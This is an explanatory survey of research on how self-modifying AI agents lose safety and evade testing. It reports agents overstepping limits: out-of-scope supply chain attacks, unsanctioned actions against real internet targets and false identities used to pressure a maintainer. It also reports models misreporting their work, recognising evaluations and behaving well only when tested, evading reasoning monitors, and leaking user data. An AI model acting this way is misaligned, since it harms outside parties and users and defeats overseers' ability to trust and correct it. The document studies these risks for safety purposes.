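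In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two memory designs, using only memories of harmless tasks that an agent had worked on. One design extracts reusable procedures in advance from a fixed set of tasks (812 for web browsing), and the other keeps adding lessons as the agent works. The researchers then gave seven language models harmful tasks in web browsing and in a simulated household.

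With the first design, the attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a larger set of 657 web tasks, the increases were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points. Chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in every combination, even allowing for their shared tests and memories, although a single increase of six tasks in 100 could be due to chance.

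With the second design, the rate rose early and stayed high. In one run of more than 800 steps, it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never fell back to its starting level.

### Changes to tools and workflows

The experiments with tools show that agents often write unsafe tools or use them unsafely. In each of 25 cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless task for which it might write a tool, and then a similar task in which careless code would leave a security hole. For example, the first task might be to unpack an archive, and the second to unpack one that could contain a path leading to a system file. Across eight language models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The experiments don't show whether self-modification made the agents less safe, because they include no measurement from before the modification.

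Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time.

The workflow experiment did include a measurement from before the modification. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a workflow that would solve more programming exercises, and the share solved rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. In the winning workflow, the language model writes three solutions independently and then picks one. The refusal rate for malicious programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though this workflow looks harmless.

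Shao and colleagues found that the last step tends to pick the more detailed solution, which may be the more harmful one. If the last step always picked a program over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. If each attempt were a refusal 36.3% of the time and the attempts were independent, the system would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are not fully independent, so the close match is partly a coincidence. But the calculation shows that a system can refuse much less often even though the model inside it hasn't changed.

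### Evolving and non-evolving agents in pairs

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that modify themselves with otherwise identical agents that don't. The agents work as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In a first series of tasks, the self-modifying agent can change its standing instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the experiment. It receives feedback on whether it completed each task, but not on whether it acted safely. The researchers then switch off self-modification and give both agents new tasks in which a habit from the first series could do harm.

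One agent added a rule to its instructions requiring all its administrative output to include the user's complete insurance numbers. In a later test, it put the user's insurance numbers, bank account number and balance into a message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner. The request had asked for these details, so the agent's mistake was to obey without considering who would read the message. The agent that did not modify itself handled the same request safely.

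Across three language models, the evolving agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the non-evolving agents. The evolving agents failed the safety criteria in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the non-evolving agents never failed them.

The non-evolving agent's zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. They first kept only tests that this agent passed. A program then revised each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolving agent failed and the non-evolving one passed. Because agents behave partly at random, a search like this would find a gap even between two identical agents.

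The count for every version that the search tried is more informative. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%), and the non-evolving agents failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 cases only the evolving agent failed, and in 242 only the other did. If self-modification had made no difference, these two numbers should have been about equal, so it seems to have increased failures. But the search was looking for requests that would make the evolving agent fail, so we can't infer from the 32.2% how often such an agent would fail in ordinary use.

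In the final 720 tests, changes to tools led to failures most often (55.8%), followed by changes to standing instructions (38.8%) and to memory (37.1%). One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

### Why caution declines

The likely explanation is that the agents change in ways that help them succeed at tasks, and nothing in the score keeps their level of caution constant. Caution could then rise or fall, but the practice tasks are nearly always harmless, so refusing one always counts as a failure, which favors less cautious agents.

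Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 2% of harmless tasks and rightly refuses 95% of harmful ones. If the score covers only harmless tasks, a change that removes every refusal can raise the score by up to 2 percentage points and can't lower it, even though the agent no longer refuses harmful tasks. A change made for some other reason can also make the agent less cautious, because the same weights and instructions govern both kinds of task.

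The experiments support parts of this explanation. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that Absolute Zero had produced, so the model was probably not copying bad examples. They also tried replacing the reward-based training with plain imitation of the correct solutions. The share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with reward-based training and to 52.25% with imitation. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to optimise may be the root cause. The comparison shows more clearly that the loss of safety doesn't depend on rewards or on self-invented problems. This fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety.

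Memories also lengthen the prompt, which might by itself make a model less careful. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37% originally and 51% with the memories. The content of the memories seems to matter more than their length. However, the extra instructions included clarifications and constraints, which may have made the models slightly more careful. In two of the ten comparisons, the rate fell below its original level.

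The researchers also mixed memories of 50 harmful tasks with the memories of harmless ones. When the agent had carried out the harmful tasks, its attack success rate rose further. When it had refused them, the rate rose much less, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the agent can become more or less cautious depending on what its memories record. A more direct test would be to run the same self-modifying system twice, once with refusals of harmful requests counted in the score and once without.

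Some of the increase in harm occurs because the agent gets better at completing tasks, including harmful ones, without becoming less cautious. Zhao and colleagues had people review the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, the reviewers attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to formatting. The agent would have failed to complete these tasks if the memories hadn't taught it to write its plans in the correct form. In the browser tests, the share attributed mainly to formatting was at most 17%.

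Greater capability may also explain part of the SEAgent result, since the trained agent had become much better at using a computer. But Shao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agent was trying to do something unsafe, regardless of whether it succeeded, and the rate of unsafe attempts rose in most categories too. A verifier should reject such a candidate whether it has become less cautious or more capable, because the user suffers the same harm.

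### Obedience and spontaneous harm

Many of these tests measure whether an agent obeys harmful requests. An agent that has stopped refusing to write ransomware is not necessarily more likely to delete its owner's files. Losing these refusals matters a great deal if strangers can use the agent, and less if its only user has good intentions.

The rates also apply only to harmful requests. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a rise in the attack success rate from 37% to 50% adds 13 harmful acts per million requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the acts are.

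Some of the tests cover harm that nobody asked for, such as falling for phishing websites, issuing unnecessary refunds and writing insecure tools. Shao and colleagues also gave agents 30 tasks with broken tools, to see whether they would invent a result. When the agents had memories of past plans, the share of invented results rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for one model and from 60% to 70% for another. Each increase is only three tasks, which could easily be chance.

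Language models judged most of the results, and their judgements mostly matched people's where researchers compared the two. In the experiment with handwritten memories, the language model and human judgements differed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each model. People checked 70 judgements for Das and colleagues and found that the judge had missed no safety failures and raised two false alarms. But Kimi K2.5 served as a judge, revised the tests and was also one of the three models under test, which makes a shared bias harder to rule out.

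Self-modification did not always make agents less safe. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the coding agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. GPT-5 gave no unsafe responses in the sales and finance cases with handwritten memories, but gave several in the medical and customer service cases.

### Attempted repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. For Absolute Zero, they trained one of the models further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For SE-Agent, they added a note that the memories were only for reference and that the agent must make its own decision. For AFlow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe solutions when picking one.

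| System and measure | Before self-modification | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| SE-Agent, refusals of malicious programs | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| AFlow, refusals of malicious programs | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered about 70% of the loss, but the gain is only 13 requests out of 400, so some of it may be luck. The added instructions recovered about a quarter of the loss in each of the other two systems. The note to SE-Agent didn't reduce its performance, and the agent still solved 60% of its 50 software problems. With the handwritten memories, a similar note reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

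An instruction helped most with malicious code hidden in software projects. When the researchers told the models to check whether a project was safe, the most careful model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. The model apparently could find much of the hidden code but usually didn't unless told to check.

Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads a modified agent's reasoning and flags dangerous plans, without changing the agent itself. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. The monitor also needs access to the agent's reasoning, and the provider of Grok 4.3, another model they tested, encrypts it.

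The false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs are much rarer than in this test. If 1 output in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor performed equally well, then in every 100,000 outputs it would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 9,700 false alarms. A person would have to check about 137 safe outputs for each harmful one caught.

Another option, which Shao and colleagues recommend, is to prevent the loss by testing each change for safety before adopting it. A gate like the Self-Healing Harness's could do this if its protected cases included harmful requests that the current agent refuses. The largest losses would be easy to detect. An agent that refuses only 54.4% of requests for malicious programs has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of refusing 20 in a row, if the requests are independent. Detecting smaller losses would take hundreds of requests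 or more, and the gate would still miss any kind of harm that its cases didn't cover.

Preventing a harmful change may be easier than removing it later. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that edits both its agents and its own procedure for improving them. The experimenters gave it practice tasks with websites that lacked properly signed security certificates, which browsers use to check a site's identity. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

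## Why can a modification pass its tests and act differently in use?

In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, an agent lost nothing by skipping the certificate check on the practice websites. Most real websites have valid certificates, and the same habit does harm there because the agent can't tell a bank from an impostor. An agent can also behave differently in testing and in use if it can tell which is which.

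### What a clean test record covers

*Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A support statistical claims about further draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B. They may still be informative about barrel B if there is another reason to think the barrels are alike.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files whenever two people are editing the same folder. On the test machines the agent always works alone, so its failure rate in testing is zero. In use, two people are editing the same folder in 1 task out of 1,000.

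| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate in testing (95% confidence) | Expected failures in the same number of tasks in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 10,000 |

All three limits are correct for tasks like the tests, but the last one is more than 3,000 times lower than the failure rate in use. More tests of the same kind would widen the gap.

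In general, let *h*(*x*) be the chance of harm in situation *x*, *q*(*x*) the frequency of that situation in testing, and *p*(*x*) its frequency in use. Then

$$\text{rate in testing} = \sum_x q(x)\,h(x), \qquad \text{rate in use} = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

If no situation is more than *M* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *M* times the failure rate in testing. With *M* = 10, 100,000 tests without a failure give a limit of 3 in 10,000. But if the tests leave out a situation, no finite *M* exists, and the verifier has to know how common the missing situations are. If they make up at most 2% of use and the verifier assumes the modification fails in all of them, the limit on the failure rate stays at about 2% however many tests the verifier runs.

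Accepting a modification can change *p*(*x*), the distribution of tasks the agent faces. People tend to give a more capable agent harder jobs and wider access, so a sample of last month's tasks may represent the current agent's work better than the modified agent's.

Doubting a test result is justified only when there are specific reasons to expect the modification to act differently in use. As Arbital points out, nobody can prove that electrons will have the same mass next year, but the inference that they will is still extremely good.

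### More options for the same goal

One reason is that a system may have more options in use than in testing. Arbital uses the term "context disaster" for cases where a system seems beneficial during development and becomes harmful once it is smarter or less confined. Its main example is an AI with the fixed goal of making people smile. The best way to achieve this goal changes as the AI gains abilities. While it is weak, it can only make people smile by performing its tasks well. Later it gains robot hands that can stretch faces into smiles, and then enough knowledge to make people smile by giving them heroin.

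The example is deliberately crude. A more ordinary one, with made-up numbers, is an agent whose goal is to close customer support tickets:

| Option | Tickets closed | Value to the company | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the customers' problems | 60 | +60 | Before and after the modification |
| Send everyone a standard apology | 25 | −5 | Before and after the modification |
| Mark every ticket in the database as closed | 900 | −500 | Only after the modification |

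Before the modification, the agent closes the most tickets by solving problems. It then writes itself a tool that can change the ticket database, and it can now close more tickets by marking them closed there. If the test environment has no such database, the modified agent will still solve problems there and pass.

Arbital states the condition for this formally. Let *V* be the value that people place on an outcome, with 0 for the outcome of not running the system at all, and let *G* be the system's own goal. At time *t*, during testing, the system can choose from a narrow set of policies. Of these, π₁ is the one with the highest expected *G* that the system can find. At a later time *u* it can choose from a wider set, and π₂ is the best it can find there. The argument describes cases in which

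$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{people}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_u[V \mid \pi_2] < 0$$

The first inequality means that, during testing, people expect the system to do more good than harm. The second means that the system forecasts this too, so it isn't deceiving anyone. The third means that it later picks a policy that, by its own forecast, leaves people worse off than if they had never run the system. It does this because it chooses by *G*, not *V*. In the ticket example, *V* is 60 for the first policy and −500 for the second.

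The inequalities describe a possibility, and nothing goes wrong if the new best option is also good for people. Arbital gives two reasons to expect trouble. One is Goodhart's law, since a search through more options is more likely to find one where the goal and the true value differ. The other is that developers may block one bad behaviour without removing the tendency behind it, and a similar behaviour that nobody has blocked then appears. For example, if the company forbids the agent to mark unsolved tickets as closed, the agent might delete them instead.

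Arbital also describes failures that can arise from more thinking alone, without new options or deception. For example, a system might weigh each possible outcome by its probability and the size of its effects. This works while the system considers only ordinary possibilities. Once it can think of stranger ones, tiny chances of enormous effects may dominate its decisions.

With the ticket agent, the company could run the candidate on a copy of the database and see what it does. That works as long as the testers know which options the agent will have. Arbital mainly addresses systems smarter than their testers, which would find options the testers had not thought of.

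### A goal that fitted only in training

A learned goal can also fail in a new situation even when the system has no new options. Several goals may fit the same training examples, and the system may learn the wrong one. Researchers often call this failure "goal misgeneralization".

Suppose developers train an agent to remove files that nobody needs, and in every practice project those files are in a folder called "tmp". An agent that has learned to remove unneeded files gets the same score as one that has learned to empty any folder called "tmp". But if a user keeps the only copy of a thesis in a "tmp" folder, the second agent deletes it, using the same command it used correctly in training.

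The ticket agent pursued exactly the goal it was given, which was a bad one. The file agent learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, and its training score could not show this. The two problems can occur together, because the learned and intended goals may first lead to different actions when the agent gains a new option. In both cases, the agent acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so a test that recreates the situation will reveal the fault.

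### Good behaviour under observation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that would pass even that test. It knows that its developers would change it or switch it off if they discovered its aims, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". He argued that behaving well in a test serves the aims of friendly and unfriendly systems equally.

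In Arbital's notation, only the second inequality changes:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\text{AI}}_t[V \mid \pi_1] < 0$$

During testing, people expect things to turn out well, while the system already predicts that they will turn out badly for people. In a more detailed version, the system predicts that people will like the results up to time *u* and dislike them afterward, and all the tests take place before *u*.

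This requires a system that plans beyond the test, knows that its aims differ from its developers', and can predict how they would react. But a system can also behave differently in testing and in use without any planning. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

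Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria then gave the tests the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Finally, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the running population and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

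The organisms had no intentions. The test removed those that copied quickly during it, which left those that copied slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. A verifier that screens thousands of candidates selects in the same way, because it keeps whatever passes. Running each test ten times would have caught nearly all the organisms that were fast half the time, since only about 1 in 1,000 of them would pass every run, but it would not have caught those that recognised the test inputs.

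### The safety test objection

The philosopher John Danaher raised testing as an objection to scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. He suggested that rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it should ensure that it poses no existential risk.

Arbital lists several ways this could fail. The developers who move fastest may be the least careful. Perhaps no system anyone can build passes a strict enough test, and someone eventually lowers the standard. The constrained environment may leak, for instance through the people who talk to the AI. A system that modifies itself may not understand the consequences of its changes. Even with careful developers and a secure environment, an AI that behaves well in the test may not behave well in use.

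Danaher wrote that accepting the idea of a treacherous turn has "pretty profound epistemic costs", because it seems that no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule one out. Yudkowsky's reply, which Arbital reproduces, is about how much evidence test results provide. Suppose someone is to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you test this person by asking for five-dollar bills. An honest person and a con man would both hand them over, so you learn almost nothing.

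To put numbers on this reasoning, suppose 1 candidate in 10 is deceptive and honest candidates always pass. A deceptive candidate behaves well in every test it recognises, but does something visibly bad in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises each test independently of the rest, the results after 100 tests are as follows.

| Share of tests the deceptive candidate recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that a candidate that passed all 100 is deceptive |
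|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

Danaher's objection holds up well in the first two rows, and Yudkowsky's reply in the last two. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often a system can tell that it is in a test, which can be measured.

Danaher later compared the worry about deceptive AI to the religious argument that any evil might serve some hidden good purpose. Arbital rejects the comparison because a con man has an obvious reason to seem trustworthy. Yudkowsky argued that short-term outward behaviour can't settle whether a system that plans strategically is deceptive, but that other evidence could help. For example, people could record the system's thoughts from the beginning, so that the record would include its first intention to hide them.

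This answer works only if the record of the system's thoughts is complete and accurate. Current language models write out reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that it saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors.

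### How often do models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced language models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. Their benchmark contains transcripts of current safety tests and of real use, and measures how well each model tells them apart. It also measures how easy each test is to recognise, so testers can find out which of their tests look artificial.

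Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's summary of the system card and related findings, reports that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. In one environment, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo said Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence for or against it being aligned, because the model expressed awareness of being evaluated so often and there were only three days for testing.

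The 41.1% and 50.6% are imprecise measures of recognition. A model may recognise a test without writing that it does, which would make the true share higher. It may also suspect a test during real work, so interpreting these figures requires knowing how often it expresses the same suspicion in ordinary use. And a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise.

OpenAI revised the system card six days after publishing it. The revision says that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

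Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in security tests where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the real internet. A model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated will attack real ones if it is misinformed or guesses wrong.

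### GPT-6 Astra in different tests

A comparison of two versions can depend heavily on the tests, as it does for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained both models, so they aren't a clean case of self-modification, and neither are the other models below. But a developer deciding whether to replace one model with the next faces much the same question as a verifier.

Astra is much more capable than Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences. Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, and Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were told to break in, so the result measures their ability, not whether they stay within their instructions.

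Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of conduct. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Gooding quotes OpenAI as saying that, in one evaluation, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

AISI's tests of conduct gave the opposite ranking. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulated security test where such attacks were out of scope, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block such activity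 (its cyber classifiers) switched off.

A rough calculation shows how the two rankings can both be correct. If we count each of OpenAI's flags and each completed attack as one harmful act, although they differ in kind and severity, the rate on coding tasks is about 0.06% for Astra and 0.13% for Sol. On tasks like AISI's, it is 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. On a mixture of the two, Astra does more harm than Sol overall if more than about 1 task in 320 resembles AISI's, and less harm otherwise. OpenAI's simulation could not have revealed Astra's higher rate on tasks like AISI's, however many coding tasks it included.

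Small differences in wording also mattered. In an earlier set of AISI simulations, which Gooding describes, the challenges were difficult and internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the model could use the internet, Astra pursued attacks outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A verifier that tested only with the prohibition would have measured a rate 30 times lower than one that tested without it. In the later tests, some complete attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope.

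Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A score that gave credit for asking would have ranked Astra above the older models, even though Astra attacked more often.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. Astra may have attacked because it had noticed that the targets weren't real, in which case the 29.2% overstates the danger in use. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since a weaker model may try to attack and fail. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's July finding that every model it tested at least sometimes tried to cheat on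 its security tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Sol's rate was 12.6%.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

In another case, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, and later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real targets on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models.

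In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents sometimes acted this way even with the correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

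The 21% also doesn't reliably estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in repeated runs of the same challenge. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests caught an intermittent fault in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 the company cancelled the release planned for October. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release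 over safety concerns*). None of the press accounts gives figures for how often these failures occurred.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A verifier that scored only task completion would probably have rated GPT-6.1 Astra above its predecessor. OpenAI rejected Astra because the company measured conduct separately.

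OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In November 2026 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, so the similar test results could mean that it behaves similarly in use, or that it recognised more of the tests.

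## How do small chances of error add up over many modifications?

A self-modifying system decides on new candidates again and again, so a chance of error that looks small for one decision can become large over a series. Here an error means a false acceptance, i.e. the verifier adopts a candidate that fails its standard. Suppose this happens with probability *p* at each change, and errors at different changes are independent. The system gets through *n* changes without an error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

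$$P(\text{at least one error in } n \text{ changes}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of *n* changes independently has a probability *p* of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance of error per change, this is about 10% over 10 changes and 63% over 100. A one-in-a-million chance per change also gives 63% over a million changes, because for small *p* the result depends almost entirely on the product *np*. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare fault in *n* tests, but here a larger *n* works against the verifier because it makes an error more likely.

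If each of *n* changes has the same chance of error, that chance has to be about 0.01/*n* to keep the total chance of error at 1%. This is 1 in 1,000 for 10 changes and 1 in 100 billion for a billion changes. In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein says 1 in 100 billion per change would be sufficient for a 99% chance of success, but isn't strictly necessary, since the chance doesn't have to be the same at every change.

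### Error budgets

If the chances of error at successive modifications are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they add up to about 1.1%, however many modifications there are. The chance of at least one error is never greater than this sum, whether or not the errors are independent, so even an endless series of these modifications has at most about a 1.1% chance of containing an error.

The chances don't have to fall that fast. A verifier can choose a total budget δ and allow the *k*th change a chance of error of δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. Each share can be written as a difference, so nearly everything cancels in the sum:

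$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\delta}{k}-\frac{\delta}{k+1}\right)=\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

The sum approaches δ as *n* grows but never exceeds it. The table uses a budget of 1%. Its last column applies the formula to a verifier that is meant to reject every version with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 and accepts a version only if it passes every test.

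| Change | Allowed chance of error | Budget used so far | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 200 | 0.50% | 53,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 11,000 | 0.91% | 93,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 1 million | 0.99% | 138,000 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 100 million | 0.999% | 184,000 |

The number of tests grows slowly because each further test reduces a bad version's chance of passing by the same factor. The billionth change would need only about 460,000 tests. This makes error budgets practical, and some statistical gates use them. But the budget limits only the chance of adopting a version that fails more than once in 10,000 tasks. Every correctly adopted version may still fail at just below that rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use.

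It's also not enough for the chance of error to shrink with each change. If the *k*th change has a 1%/*k* chance of error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 13% over a million changes and 19% over a billion. It keeps rising towards 100%, but so slowly that few real systems would make enough changes to get close.

### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky on statistical tests

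In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky warned against relying on average test scores. He described the aim as avoiding a significant "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe at each modification, meaning the risk that a change still carries when every earlier change has gone well. In the comments, he spoke of a billion successive modifications.

Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of error at every change. In the first, the errors are independent, so the chance of at least one error over 100 changes is 63%. In the second, the method of checking has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed method gets every change wrong. The chance of at least one error over 100 changes is then only 1%, and if the first change is safe, the later ones add no risk. Yudkowsky was interested in mathematical proof partly because it could produce this second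 pattern. Proofs that rest on the same axioms fail together if the axioms are false.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, objected that statistical methods can also give extremely strong guarantees, such as a failure probability of at most 10<sup>−100</sup>. Yudkowsky asked how a test could show this without trying 10<sup>100</sup> examples. He allowed an exception for problems where each trial has an independent 50% chance of exposing a bad candidate. Some tests for prime numbers work this way. A number that isn't prime has at least a 50% chance of failing each random trial, so its chance of passing 333 trials is less than 10<sup>−100</sup>. A fault in a general-purpose agent, however, might show up less than once in a billion runs.

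Steinhardt replied that the number of samples needed depends on the guarantee. Far fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> samples are enough to show, with a chance of error below 10<sup>−100</sup>, that two versions' average scores differ by at most 0.01. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 4.6 million independent paired tests are enough to measure the difference in average score to within 0.01 with that chance of error.

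If each task is scored from 0 to 1, a change that makes an agent destroy data in 1 task out of 10,000 lowers its average score by at most 0.0001. A guarantee of the average score to within 0.01 therefore cannot rule out such a change, however small the guarantee's chance of error.

Steinhardt also argued that a verifier can exploit structure in the problem. Without any structure, testing could do no better than the number of samples allows, but nobody could prove anything about the problem either. Yudkowsky answered that he would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of error per modification from any source, if the assumptions behind it were true. Even with 10<sup>100</sup> samples, a guarantee would be only as good as the belief that the samples came from exactly the same distribution as the situations the modification would face.

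The only way he knew to get such numbers was to start from parts that rarely fail and prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Suppose a program has a million instructions, each with an independent chance of 10<sup>−15</sup> of going wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 10<sup>−9</sup>, but the chance that at least two do, which the proof doesn't cover, is about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a power surge could damage many parts at once. Another commenter pointed out that current hardware fails far more often than once in 10<sup>100</sup> runs, so a proof checked by a computer doesn't reach that level of certainty either.

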